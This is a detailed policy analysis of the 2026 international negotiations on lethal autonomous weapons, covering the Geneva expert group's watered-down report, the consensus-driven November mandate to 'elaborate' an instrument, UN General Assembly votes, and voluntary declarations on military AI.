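A proposal to add "with lethal force" revived the argument over lethality. Belgium feared that the phrase would exclude some weapons, while Greece considered lethality crucial. The chair said that the paragraph covers any system with the relevant capability when someone uses it, which makes it hard to use the word "lethal" to argue that a weapon falls outside the paragraph. If the text later becomes a treaty, lawyers could cite his statement as drafting history but not as part of the treaty, and the paragraph leaves room for governments to adopt a different understanding later.

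### What the group removed

The final report does not contain everything that was in the drafts. Human Rights Watch, which called it "significantly watered down", lists most of the losses, and the earlier texts and transcripts help to date them:

- Military targets: the restriction to objects that are military by nature had gone by July, long before the last session.
- Manufacture and transfer: the December draft told states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.
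- Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability: the July draft required all four. On 3 September the chair said he had clarified some terms, apparently these, that certain delegations did not accept as agreed legal language. The final report omits them.
- Ethical considerations: the December draft required due regard for them, and the final report does not mention them.
- Design and development: the December draft said that states must take its rules into account when designing and developing weapons as well as when using them. Human Rights Watch reports that the references to design and development have gone.
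- Human review of targets: The Washington Post reported that the group had also deleted a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had identified.

Dropping the word "predictable" probably changes the law very little, because the law already requires a commander to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, which nobody can do with an unpredictable weapon. The chair also said the final report still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. Dropping traceability and explainability matters more, because they help an investigator establish afterwards what a weapon did and why, and no other rule clearly requires them.

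Removing design and development from the text shifts the burden to the commander. The final report no longer calls on engineers to take the rules on control into account, so a commander may receive a weapon he cannot properly control, such as a drone with no means of recall, and have to refuse to use it. A legal review may still identify such a weapon, and the report keeps measures for various stages of a weapon's life.

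Human Rights Watch also says that the report narrows the applicable law from international law as a whole to humanitarian law alone. The chair instead spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is close to the wording of the Convention's preamble. Australia thought this phrase included the law of state responsibility, and Norway thought it covered human rights law as far as it applies in war. If the chair described the final wording accurately, the report narrowed the applicable law less than Human Rights Watch suggests.

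The reported deletion of human review is the hardest to match to the earlier drafts. A rule that a person must review every target before a strike would contradict paragraph 25, which describes weapons that need no such review. The newspaper may have meant the human assessment of legal obligations in measure (a), which the United States had openly proposed to replace.

### The closed final hours

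The Post's story of 26 September relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). A summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), says that American and Russian diplomats made extensive changes on the last day, in a closed meeting with the United Nations cameras off and civil-society observers out of the room. It also says that each country had brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations, and that small delegations could not keep up with the pace of changes. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, places the rewriting in the final 15 hours. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) says the two countries "forced" the removals.

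The public record confirms some of this. The United Nations transcript shows that on the morning of 3 September the chair kept the disputed language on human assessment in his draft and said he would discuss the main paragraphs on human control informally that evening. UNODA lists no formal session for the morning of 4 September. That evening the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline, and the group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

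But the record does not show who asked for each deletion. Austria named nobody. Human Rights Watch does blame Russia and the United States, among others, but if observers had left the room, its account of those hours must be secondhand. Other states also wanted a shorter text. On 1 September Israel had proposed cutting measure (a) after its first sentence, and China had asked to delete much of the measure.

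Closed meetings are also normal in such talks, and the chair had announced his at the start of the week. The more serious complaint is about speed, because a delegation with one or two diplomats can hardly check the legal effect of each deletion while twenty lawyers produce more. Switzerland, Brazil and Belgium had warned on 3 September against weakening the text further, but none of them blocked the weaker version.

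### American and Russian reasons

In public, the United States described its concern as legal accuracy. Its delegate said on 3 September that the text must state existing legal principles correctly and clearly mark anything else, because governments belong to different treaties. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters on the last day of the talks, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that the United States had also sent formal requests for support to at least six countries, according to two diplomats. One of the diplomats saw this as an effort to reach consensus.

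The legal argument has some merit. Humanitarian law does not use "explainable" as a test, and a report that called it a legal requirement could mislead officers who relied on it. But the group could have kept the four terms as good practice instead of deleting them. The December draft had a section listing what states should do "in addition to their legal obligations".

The Americans may have feared that good practice would not stay voluntary. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) records that in March the campaign coalition had asked the group to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" so that the measures in that section could become binding. A government that wants flexibility has reason to resist even a modest list of measures if others plan to turn it into law.

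The Post also pointed out that the 2023 US directive contains provisions much like those the diplomats deleted. A government can demand more of its own forces than international law does, so this isn't necessarily hypocritical.

Russia gave a broader reason. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate said he saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions because existing law applies fully, and that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm in war. He also repeated Russia's view that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. A government with that view would object to a common list of measures even if every item on it were sensible.

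Critics reply that such freedom defeats the purpose of the text. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Sri Lanka had told the group that even the words "directly or indirectly" created a loophole, because a state could reduce human control to programming before the mission. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considers the final report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

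### Agreement on different terms

On the last evening, Türkiye's delegate denied that the report creates new obligations and said that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. She cited six paragraphs as examples of those that use "must", but not paragraph 35, which is apparently the one on control and human judgement. In the versions that delegates quoted during the week, the clause on control and judgement said only that they "are needed".

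Other governments had stressed the report's limited legal status before they accepted it. Portugal said the group was neither codifying nor developing international law, and France reminded colleagues that the text was not a treaty. France saw elements in the text that governments could refine later, whereas Türkiye said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

An article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, says that the report "does little more than reiterate" existing humanitarian law. This is broadly right about the duties in the report, but less so about paragraph 25, because humanitarian law has no definition of an autonomous weapon. Britain has now joined a consensus on wording that covers any weapon capable of choosing its own targets, so British ministers will find it harder to return to their narrow 2017 definition.

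## How the consensus rule shaped the November 2026 mandate

The September report gave governments a text they could turn into a treaty, but the expert group's mandate from the parties to the Convention was due to expire at the end of 2026. The parties had to agree on a new mandate at their review conference, which is held about every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November. Most of them wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Early on 21 November, they agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, without deciding whether it will be binding.

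### What a single objection can do

The president puts forward a text, and the conference adopts it without a vote if no state objects. A government can let a text it dislikes pass, as Türkiye did in September. But any single country can block an agreement, as ABC News explained, however many others support it.

There is a serious argument for the consensus rule: a treaty that the main arms producers reject would cover few of the weapons in question, and a veto gives those producers a reason to stay in the talks. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group in September that discussions were most productive within the Convention and "on the basis of consensus".

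Consensus favours governments that don't need a decision. If the parties had agreed on nothing in November, the expert group would have had no mandate for 2027. Governments that wanted no new rules could accept that, but those that wanted a treaty would have had to start again elsewhere, so they had more reason to compromise as time ran out. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays a Politico report that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing.

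The opponents also had reason to avoid a complete failure, because it would have strengthened the case for talks outside the Convention, where they would have no veto. That may be why they accepted a mandate at all.

A state can also use the consensus rule to block procedural decisions. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). The European Union attends as an observer, and a Western diplomat had predicted that Russia would try to stop it from speaking. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, Reuters, 2026) reported that some formal meetings were cancelled because of Russia's objections. The parties continued informally, without the European Union and other observers.

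Reaching Critical Will recorded that the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, under a shortened format agreed beforehand. Russia is not the only country to have used its veto. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others blocked any move towards binding rules at the previous review conference.

The United States and Russia could each decline to join a protocol, but one adopted with their consent would still be awkward for both. Other governments could cite it as an agreed reading of the law of war, and wide acceptance might help create a customary rule. Allies that joined might refuse to take part in operations with weapons they had given up. A government that prevents the negotiations avoids these problems and does not have to explain why it rejected the result.

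### The plans on the table

The fastest plan came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee handling the subject, published a slower plan on 23 October. His plan, described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), provided for 15 negotiating days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. That was five more days in total, with the draft protocol due a year later. Both plans named a protocol as the goal, so either would have settled the legal form at the outset.

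The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to a Reuters report from the opening day, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026). In September a senior diplomat had told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over six months and that Russia, India and Türkiye supported it. Russia had not announced its position when the conference opened, but during the week it argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, it also cited one of its older working papers, which said the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

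Britain, France and Germany stood between the two camps. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that they proposed to negotiate an instrument and leave its legal status open. Politico reported that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany wanted an "international instrument". But the same report quotes two EU diplomats who listed Britain among the states resisting binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel.

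There is a reasonable case for the middle position, which defers the choice of legal form. Governments may find it easier to agree on what a commander must do if they can decide afterwards whether to make it law. Under consensus, though, any government that opposes a decision can keep the question open. Governments that hope never to make the choice can support the same wording as those that sincerely want to postpone it.

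### Ninety-eight states

The most widely quoted measure of support for a treaty comes from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* halfway through the conference. Jurist describes the criterion more loosely, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument. The count could therefore include a government that doesn't want a treaty but would join talks if others wanted them.

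Farge gives a similar figure of around 100 countries in favour of binding rules soon, but does not explain how it was calculated. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the Convention, that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. Being ready to negotiate from that draft is a more specific commitment than favouring binding rules, so the gap between the counts does not show that almost thirty governments changed their minds in three months.

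A count of states in favour of "negotiating" does not separate those that insist on a treaty from those that only want talks. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a website's summary of a Guardian article, lists France and Germany among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not join them. Yet by the conference, France and Germany were reportedly content to leave the legal status of the outcome open.

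Most parties probably did support negotiating a binding agreement. Reuters reported before the conference that a majority of the 128 did, and an October vote in the General Assembly also showed broad support for negotiations. If all 98 states are parties to the Convention, a third of them could be only open to a treaty and the rest would still make up half the membership. But a larger or firmer majority would not have changed the result, because the decision required consensus.

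### Whether existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel oppose a treaty mainly on the ground that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Its rules do not mention any technology, so they still apply when technology changes. They applied to guided missiles, for example, without a separate treaty. A commander who sends the radar-hunting drone over a crowded town, without any way to limit what it hits, already violates them. A manufacturer cannot avoid a general rule by changing a design, whereas a treaty written for today's drones might not cover the next kind.

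Opponents also argue that new rules would restrict useful weapons. If an enemy jams every radio link near a village where its tanks are hiding, a drone that can finish its attack alone may destroy one tank and little else. If a treaty forbade the drone because no operator could stop it, the commander might lawfully shell the tanks with artillery instead and do more damage to the village. States that joined the treaty would have to give up such drones, while their enemies might keep them.

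The ICRC replies that existing law does not adequately address the particular risks of these weapons. Its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) emphasises that users are uncertain what a weapon will strike. The duty to verify targets does not specify how to verify a target that nobody has yet identified.

The UN and ICRC wrote in a 2023 joint call for a treaty that, without a specific agreement, states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply". The September disputes over deactivation and human assessment confirmed this. Governments that maintain existing law is sufficient may disagree about what that law requires.

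A defender of existing law can answer that such disagreement is normal, that lawyers also disagree about proportionality, and that they would disagree about the terms of a new treaty. A treaty might also weaken the old rules. If a protocol required a means of deactivation, a state that did not join could cite it as evidence that the general law contains no such duty, because otherwise the protocol would not have needed to create one. Drafters can add a clause preserving existing obligations, but a government could still make the argument.

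This is a stronger reason to draft a treaty carefully than to have none. Some of the proposed rules would also be much clearer than the ones they supplement. For example, a ban on weapons that select people as targets would settle a question for soldiers that the general principles leave open. The main advocates also do not want to prohibit everything. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported that their renewed appeal in August called for bans and restrictions, but not a blanket ban.

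The opponents' two arguments also fit together less well than they seem to, because a treaty can deprive a government of a lawful weapon only by forbidding something that existing law permits. The dispute is then about whether the law should permit that weapon. A government can consistently hold that a treaty would be superfluous where it repeats the law and harmful where it adds to it, but to show the harm it has to say which weapons it wants to keep and why their benefits outweigh the danger. The example of the jammed drone and the tanks supports that case for attacks on military vehicles, but offers much less support for a drone that hunts people.

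### The last night

By Thursday evening, 19 November, this dispute had entered the text of the mandate. Delegates had drafted a sentence under which the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". That detail comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the fullest account of the drafts. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of the negotiating took place behind closed doors. By his account, the main wording changed as follows:

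- Thursday evening: the key phrases were in square brackets, which mark words that delegates have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- Friday afternoon: a new draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what this was, since the Convention is itself a framework to which states attach protocols.
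- Friday night: the draft went back to a plain "protocol". It then became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and after that the presumption disappeared.
- About 2 a.m. on Saturday: the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m.: "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

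News agencies confirm the outline. Farge reported that negotiators argued for hours overnight about a few words. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", but he did not name them. Løvold writes that Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

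The loss of the word "protocol" mattered most. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled the legal status of the result, but an "instrument" can be a treaty, a set of guidelines or a mixture of the two.

The choice of "elaborate" over "negotiate" in the Geneva mandate is a smaller concession than it sounds, because diplomats have written binding law under that verb. "Negotiate" would have implied that the parties at least intended to reach an agreement. But in 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. The cybercrime mandate did specify a convention as its goal, however, while the Geneva mandate specifies nothing as definite.

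The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" nearly repeats part of the Convention's full title, which refers to prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain weapons. If the mandate had included those words, the experts would have had to propose some limits, even if only voluntary ones. Because it omits them, a document that only recommended better training and testing could satisfy the mandate.

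Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That conclusion fits Russia better than the United States, which had asked for five years and a non-binding result but got two years with the result undecided. US influence probably shows most in the removal of the word "protocol", which the United States had opposed from the start. The available accounts suggest that Russia was behind the last two cuts.

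### What the parties adopted

According to Jurist, which cites the conference's draft final document, the expert group will work on an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Politico adds that the group is to report back in 2028 and that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. Under the old mandate, quoted in a United Nations (2025) document, the experts had to produce only "a set of elements of an instrument". They must now deliver the instrument itself in 2028.

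Every later stage also requires consensus, first among the experts on the text and then among the parties on any recommendation. The United States or Russia could therefore block a protocol in 2028. Ireland or Brazil could likewise block a voluntary framework, but they would again have to choose between a weak result and none. Unless they can take the subject to another forum, they will probably face the same pressure to give way as in November.

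### Half full or half empty

Thöni called the decision a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, and told reporters that even in a divided world "multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results". The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. According to Jurist, the Swiss also argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. This is a fair defence of the president, who could not overrule Russia, but it is less convincing as a defence of the outcome, which may achieve little even if it was the best available.

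Thöni told AFP that the next two years should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. That would restore in practice much of what the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had meant. But this was his own description of the task, and a delegation that disagrees can point out that the parties removed the phrase.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, was more cautious. She also spoke of a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". It looks better than the outcome of the 2021 conference, because the parties have now set a date and asked for a finished text.

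The 2023 appeal urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026, but they are at least two years behind that schedule and have not begun formal negotiations. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed it was enough to talk about the issue "for the 14th year".

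The harm done by the delay depends on what armed forces do in the meantime. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country had backed the one-year plan, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy". A government without autonomous weapons gives up little by accepting limits on them. By 2028 more governments will probably have bought such weapons and trained crews to use them, which will give them a stronger reason to veto a rule that would take the weapons out of service.

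## General Assembly votes and voluntary declarations

In the United Nations General Assembly in New York, 163 governments voted for the word "negotiate" three weeks before the Geneva conference dropped it. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but it can only recommend what states should do about their weapons. Since 2023, groups of governments have also endorsed voluntary declarations on military AI, which create no legal duty either. Such texts can help lead to a binding rule, or give governments an excuse not to make one.

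### Four resolutions on autonomous weapons

Each autumn a draft resolution goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all 193 member states. The full Assembly, or plenary, votes on the same text some weeks later. The two vote counts differ partly because some delegations miss one of the votes.

The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records the Assembly's modest request in 2023 that the Secretary-General collect governments' views, including on the role of humans in the use of force, and write a report. The United States supported the request but opposed any "parallel process" that would weaken the Geneva expert group. Russia voted no, arguing that the resolution would weaken the group, and said it opposed both a treaty and a moratorium.

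In 2024 the Assembly added informal consultations in New York for the following year, open to non-governmental organisations as well as states (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). Caribbean and Pacific countries gained most, because many of them have no diplomats in Geneva or have not joined the Convention, as Article 36 pointed out. The Assembly did not order treaty negotiations, which Human Rights Watch (2024) blames on a small number of states, notably the United States. Stop Killer Robots complained that a few "highly-militarised states" had demanded a narrower text. The United States was among the 166 states that voted in favour (UN General Assembly, 2024, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*), so the majority was that large partly because the sponsors asked for so little.

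By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate from the Geneva rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) was more cautious, calling on the Convention's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed the committee's vote for this text and turned its attention to the Geneva talks. Løvold reports that in October 2026 the committee went further and called on the parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

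| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | United Nations |
| Plenary, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Human Rights Watch |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Human Rights Watch |
| Plenary, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | UN General Assembly |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Stop Killer Robots |
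| Plenary, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | United Nations |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Løvold |

No plenary vote count for the 2026 resolution appears to have been published by early December. In the committee, support barely changed over four years while the request grew from a report to negotiations, which is better evidence of progress than any single vote total.

### Who changed sides

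The United States voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and against them in 2025 and 2026. The stronger wording of the later texts might explain the reversal, but American policy also seems to have changed. In 2025 the United States opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general, which mainly arranged three days of informal talks, although it had voted for a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports the American objection that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

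India moved the other way. In the 2023 committee vote, it opposed the whole resolution and was the only state to vote against a paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons. It abstained in the 2024 plenary. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* does not list India among the states that opposed the resolution or abstained in 2025, so India either voted yes or did not vote.

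Israel went from abstaining to voting no. Russia has opposed every resolution. China and Türkiye abstained in the 2023 committee vote and in the 2024 and 2025 plenary votes, although China has itself proposed a narrow ban. In 2026 the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea cast the five votes against.

Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states all abstained in 2024, presumably because they did not want to discourage weapons they might need against Russia. A year later, only Poland was still abstaining. If concern about Russia does explain the abstentions, the change matters more than another yes vote from a country with no drones, because these governments expect to use the weapons a treaty would regulate.

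### What the votes prove about human control

The 2025 resolution does not contain the words "human control". Its preamble stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", which would be compatible with almost any weapon that a person switches on. It also reaffirms that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, a rule that already bound them. Neither passage would require a government that voted for it to give up any drones.

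On the same day, the Assembly used much firmer language about nuclear weapons, demanding that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Only 118 states voted for that resolution, with nine against and 44 abstaining. The United States, Britain and France voted no, although in 2022 they had jointly said they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to other parts of the text. Still, a government that willingly gives an assurance in its own words can object when other states demand it.

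In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a series of General Assembly resolutions may show states coming to accept a customary rule. It found that the resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not establish such acceptance, because so many states had voted against them or abstained. Far fewer states oppose the resolutions on autonomous weapons, but the content of these resolutions makes them weak evidence of a customary rule. A state that votes to negotiate a rule gives little sign of believing that the rule already binds it, and may even be implying that it does not.

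The Assembly has more power over its own work. It can order a report or convene a meeting, and the United Nations has to carry that out. The 2023 request was useful because it led governments to put their positions in writing. Britain's circular definition of fully autonomous weapons, for example, dates from its 2024 submission. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt valued the resolutions for a similar reason, telling the Arms Control Association that they gave states "this other avenue" to express what ought to be done, even without progress in Geneva.

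### The Secretary-General's deadline

In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states conclude a treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all others. That October he repeated the deadline in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. Neither can oblige a state to negotiate, but campaigners now had a date to hold governments to. The Convention's parties then gave the expert group the same deadline without promising a treaty.

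The Assembly never adopted the Secretary-General's deadline, and its description of his request became weaker. In 2024 it noted his calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations, in the passage that Human Rights Watch quotes. In 2025 it noted his calls to "commence" them, along with his remark that the work in Geneva was moving in the right direction.

Guterres and the ICRC renewed their joint appeal in August 2026, but by November it was too late to conclude anything that year. In a video message to the Geneva review conference, Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). On 18 November the ICRC warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control. The mandate the parties adopted three days later omitted the phrase Guterres had asked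 for.

### The American declaration

The United States prefers voluntary commitments. In 2023 it wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, presenting a draft in February and the final version in November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but China, Russia and India had not.

The declaration covers more than the Geneva text, because it applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. But it does not promise human control over each use of force. States must be accountable for using AI, which includes keeping its use in military operations within a "responsible human chain of command and control". Other measures resemble the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09:

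- Oversight: senior officials supervise the development and deployment of AI with serious consequences, such as weapons.
- Training: the people who use a system understand its limits well enough to make informed judgements and to avoid automation bias.
- Testing: states test systems rigorously for their intended uses, throughout their service life.
- Safeguards: states can detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by deactivating the system.

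An air force could do all of this and still launch the radar-hunting drone over a district where jamming will prevent its recall. The February draft also included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that sentence had been removed by November.

Under Joe Biden, American officials brought the endorsing states together in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups on putting the measures into practice. Donald Trump's administration does not appear to have withdrawn the American endorsement, but it has done little in public to promote the declaration, and its votes at the United Nations suggest that it does not want to lead such efforts. So the United States probably still counts as an endorser but no longer acts as a sponsor. Because the declaration is voluntary, a government can abandon it simply by losing interest, without the formal notice that leaving a treaty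 would require.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action that stressed human responsibility and oversight. India and Israel took part but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

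The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific "blueprint for action". The blueprint called for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, and brought back the principle of human control over nuclear decisions. About 60 governments again endorsed the text, including the United States but not China.

At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text. Its 20 principles affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI, and they encourage clear chains of command and the sharing of information about national oversight. Britain, France and Germany endorsed it. The United States and China, the two largest military powers, declined, even though the text was not binding and ignoring it later would have had few legal consequences.

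### How a voluntary text can harden

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that voluntary texts can be a sensible first step, because governments can agree on them more quickly than on binding ones, give up less sovereignty, and learn how a rule works before deciding whether to make it binding. A government unsure how autonomous weapons will develop has good reason to start with a voluntary text.

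A shared vocabulary is part of the process. The phrase "responsible chain of command" in the American declaration also appears in the Geneva drafts. If the Pentagon removes an idea from its own directive, other governments that have adopted it may keep using it. National reporting adds to the effect, because a ministry that has to describe its oversight needs to have some in place, and critics can compare the description with what its forces do. The declaration asks states to publicise their commitment to its measures, but nobody checks whether they have carried them out.

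A voluntary text can also serve as the draft of a treaty. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union each said they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in space. That October the General Assembly welcomed the two statements and called on all states not to place such weapons in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 turned the request into an obligation in nearly the same words.

That case was unusually easy. The only two countries able to break the rule had already accepted it, and ground-based missiles gave them a better way to deliver nuclear weapons. Autonomous drones, by contrast, are already useful to the armed forces that would have to limit them, and the United States and Russia have not agreed on what the limit should be.

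### How it can take a treaty's place

Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack are less optimistic in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010). They argue that when powerful states disagree about who would gain from a rule, they may use voluntary texts to weaken binding law or keep it from developing. Opponents of a treaty can then point to an existing process and question the need for another.

For example, before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, the United States and other industrial countries wanted a treaty to protect forests. Malaysia, India and other developing countries saw this as interference with their right to use their own land. The summit adopted a set of principles instead, and the negotiators put the words "non-legally binding" in the title. Governments returned to the idea of a treaty several times, but in 2007 they adopted another voluntary instrument, and there is still no global forest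 treaty.

The principles may not have caused this. Their opponents would probably have refused a treaty anyway, leaving no agreement. But more than thirty years of further talks did not turn the voluntary text into law, because the countries that objected in 1992 had no new reason to accept an obligation.

On present evidence, the case of autonomous weapons looks more like that of forests than that of space. In Geneva, the United States wanted a non-binding agreement as the final result, not as a step towards a treaty. If the expert group produces a voluntary framework in 2028, its wording will strongly affect how easily it could become law. The Assembly's 1963 request was easy to turn into law because it named one forbidden act. A voluntary ban on autonomous weapons that target people could be copied into a treaty in the same way, but a promise of "appropriate human involvement" would leave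 negotiators with most of their work still to do.

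## What the campaign for a treaty does and achieves

Advocacy groups cannot vote in the UN General Assembly in New York or block a text at the weapons talks in Geneva, so they depend on governments to act for them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition for a treaty on autonomous weapons, formed in 2012, launched publicly in 2013 and now has more than 300 member organisations.

The groups campaigning for a treaty do different jobs. Human Rights Watch lobbies governments and comments on the drafts, and Article 36 specialises in wording. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports on the talks and archives their documents. The Future of Life Institute came to the subject from a wider concern about the risks of AI. Magnus Løvold writes Lex International's newsletter on the negotiations.

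The campaign's influence on the vocabulary of the talks is fairly easy to trace, but governments that changed their policy because of it are much harder to find.

### The demands of August 2026

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) told governments what the coalition wanted from them before the end of the year. The main requests can be compared with what happened:

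| Request in August 2026 | Result by early December |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the experts' text and do not cut it | The experts cut several provisions in September |
| Support negotiations in the General Assembly's First Committee | 163 states voted for a resolution calling for them |
| Agree in Geneva to negotiate a protocol | The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument of undecided legal status |
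| Limit the negotiations to one year | The new mandate runs for two years |
| Use the negotiations to ban autonomous weapons that target people | No negotiations have begun, and the experts' text contains no such ban |

The campaign succeeded where a majority was enough to make a decision, but failed where one objection could block it. The table is therefore a poor measure of how many governments the campaign had persuaded. Even if every government except Russia's had accepted all five requests, the result in Geneva might have been much the same.

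After 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate, the campaign group Article 36 wrote in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that a veto by Russia, the United States or others was "possible (bordering on likely)". The group still valued the declaration as a sign of how many governments thought the draft was ready. It also called a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons critical for protecting civilians, but admitted that the draft was unlikely to include one soon.

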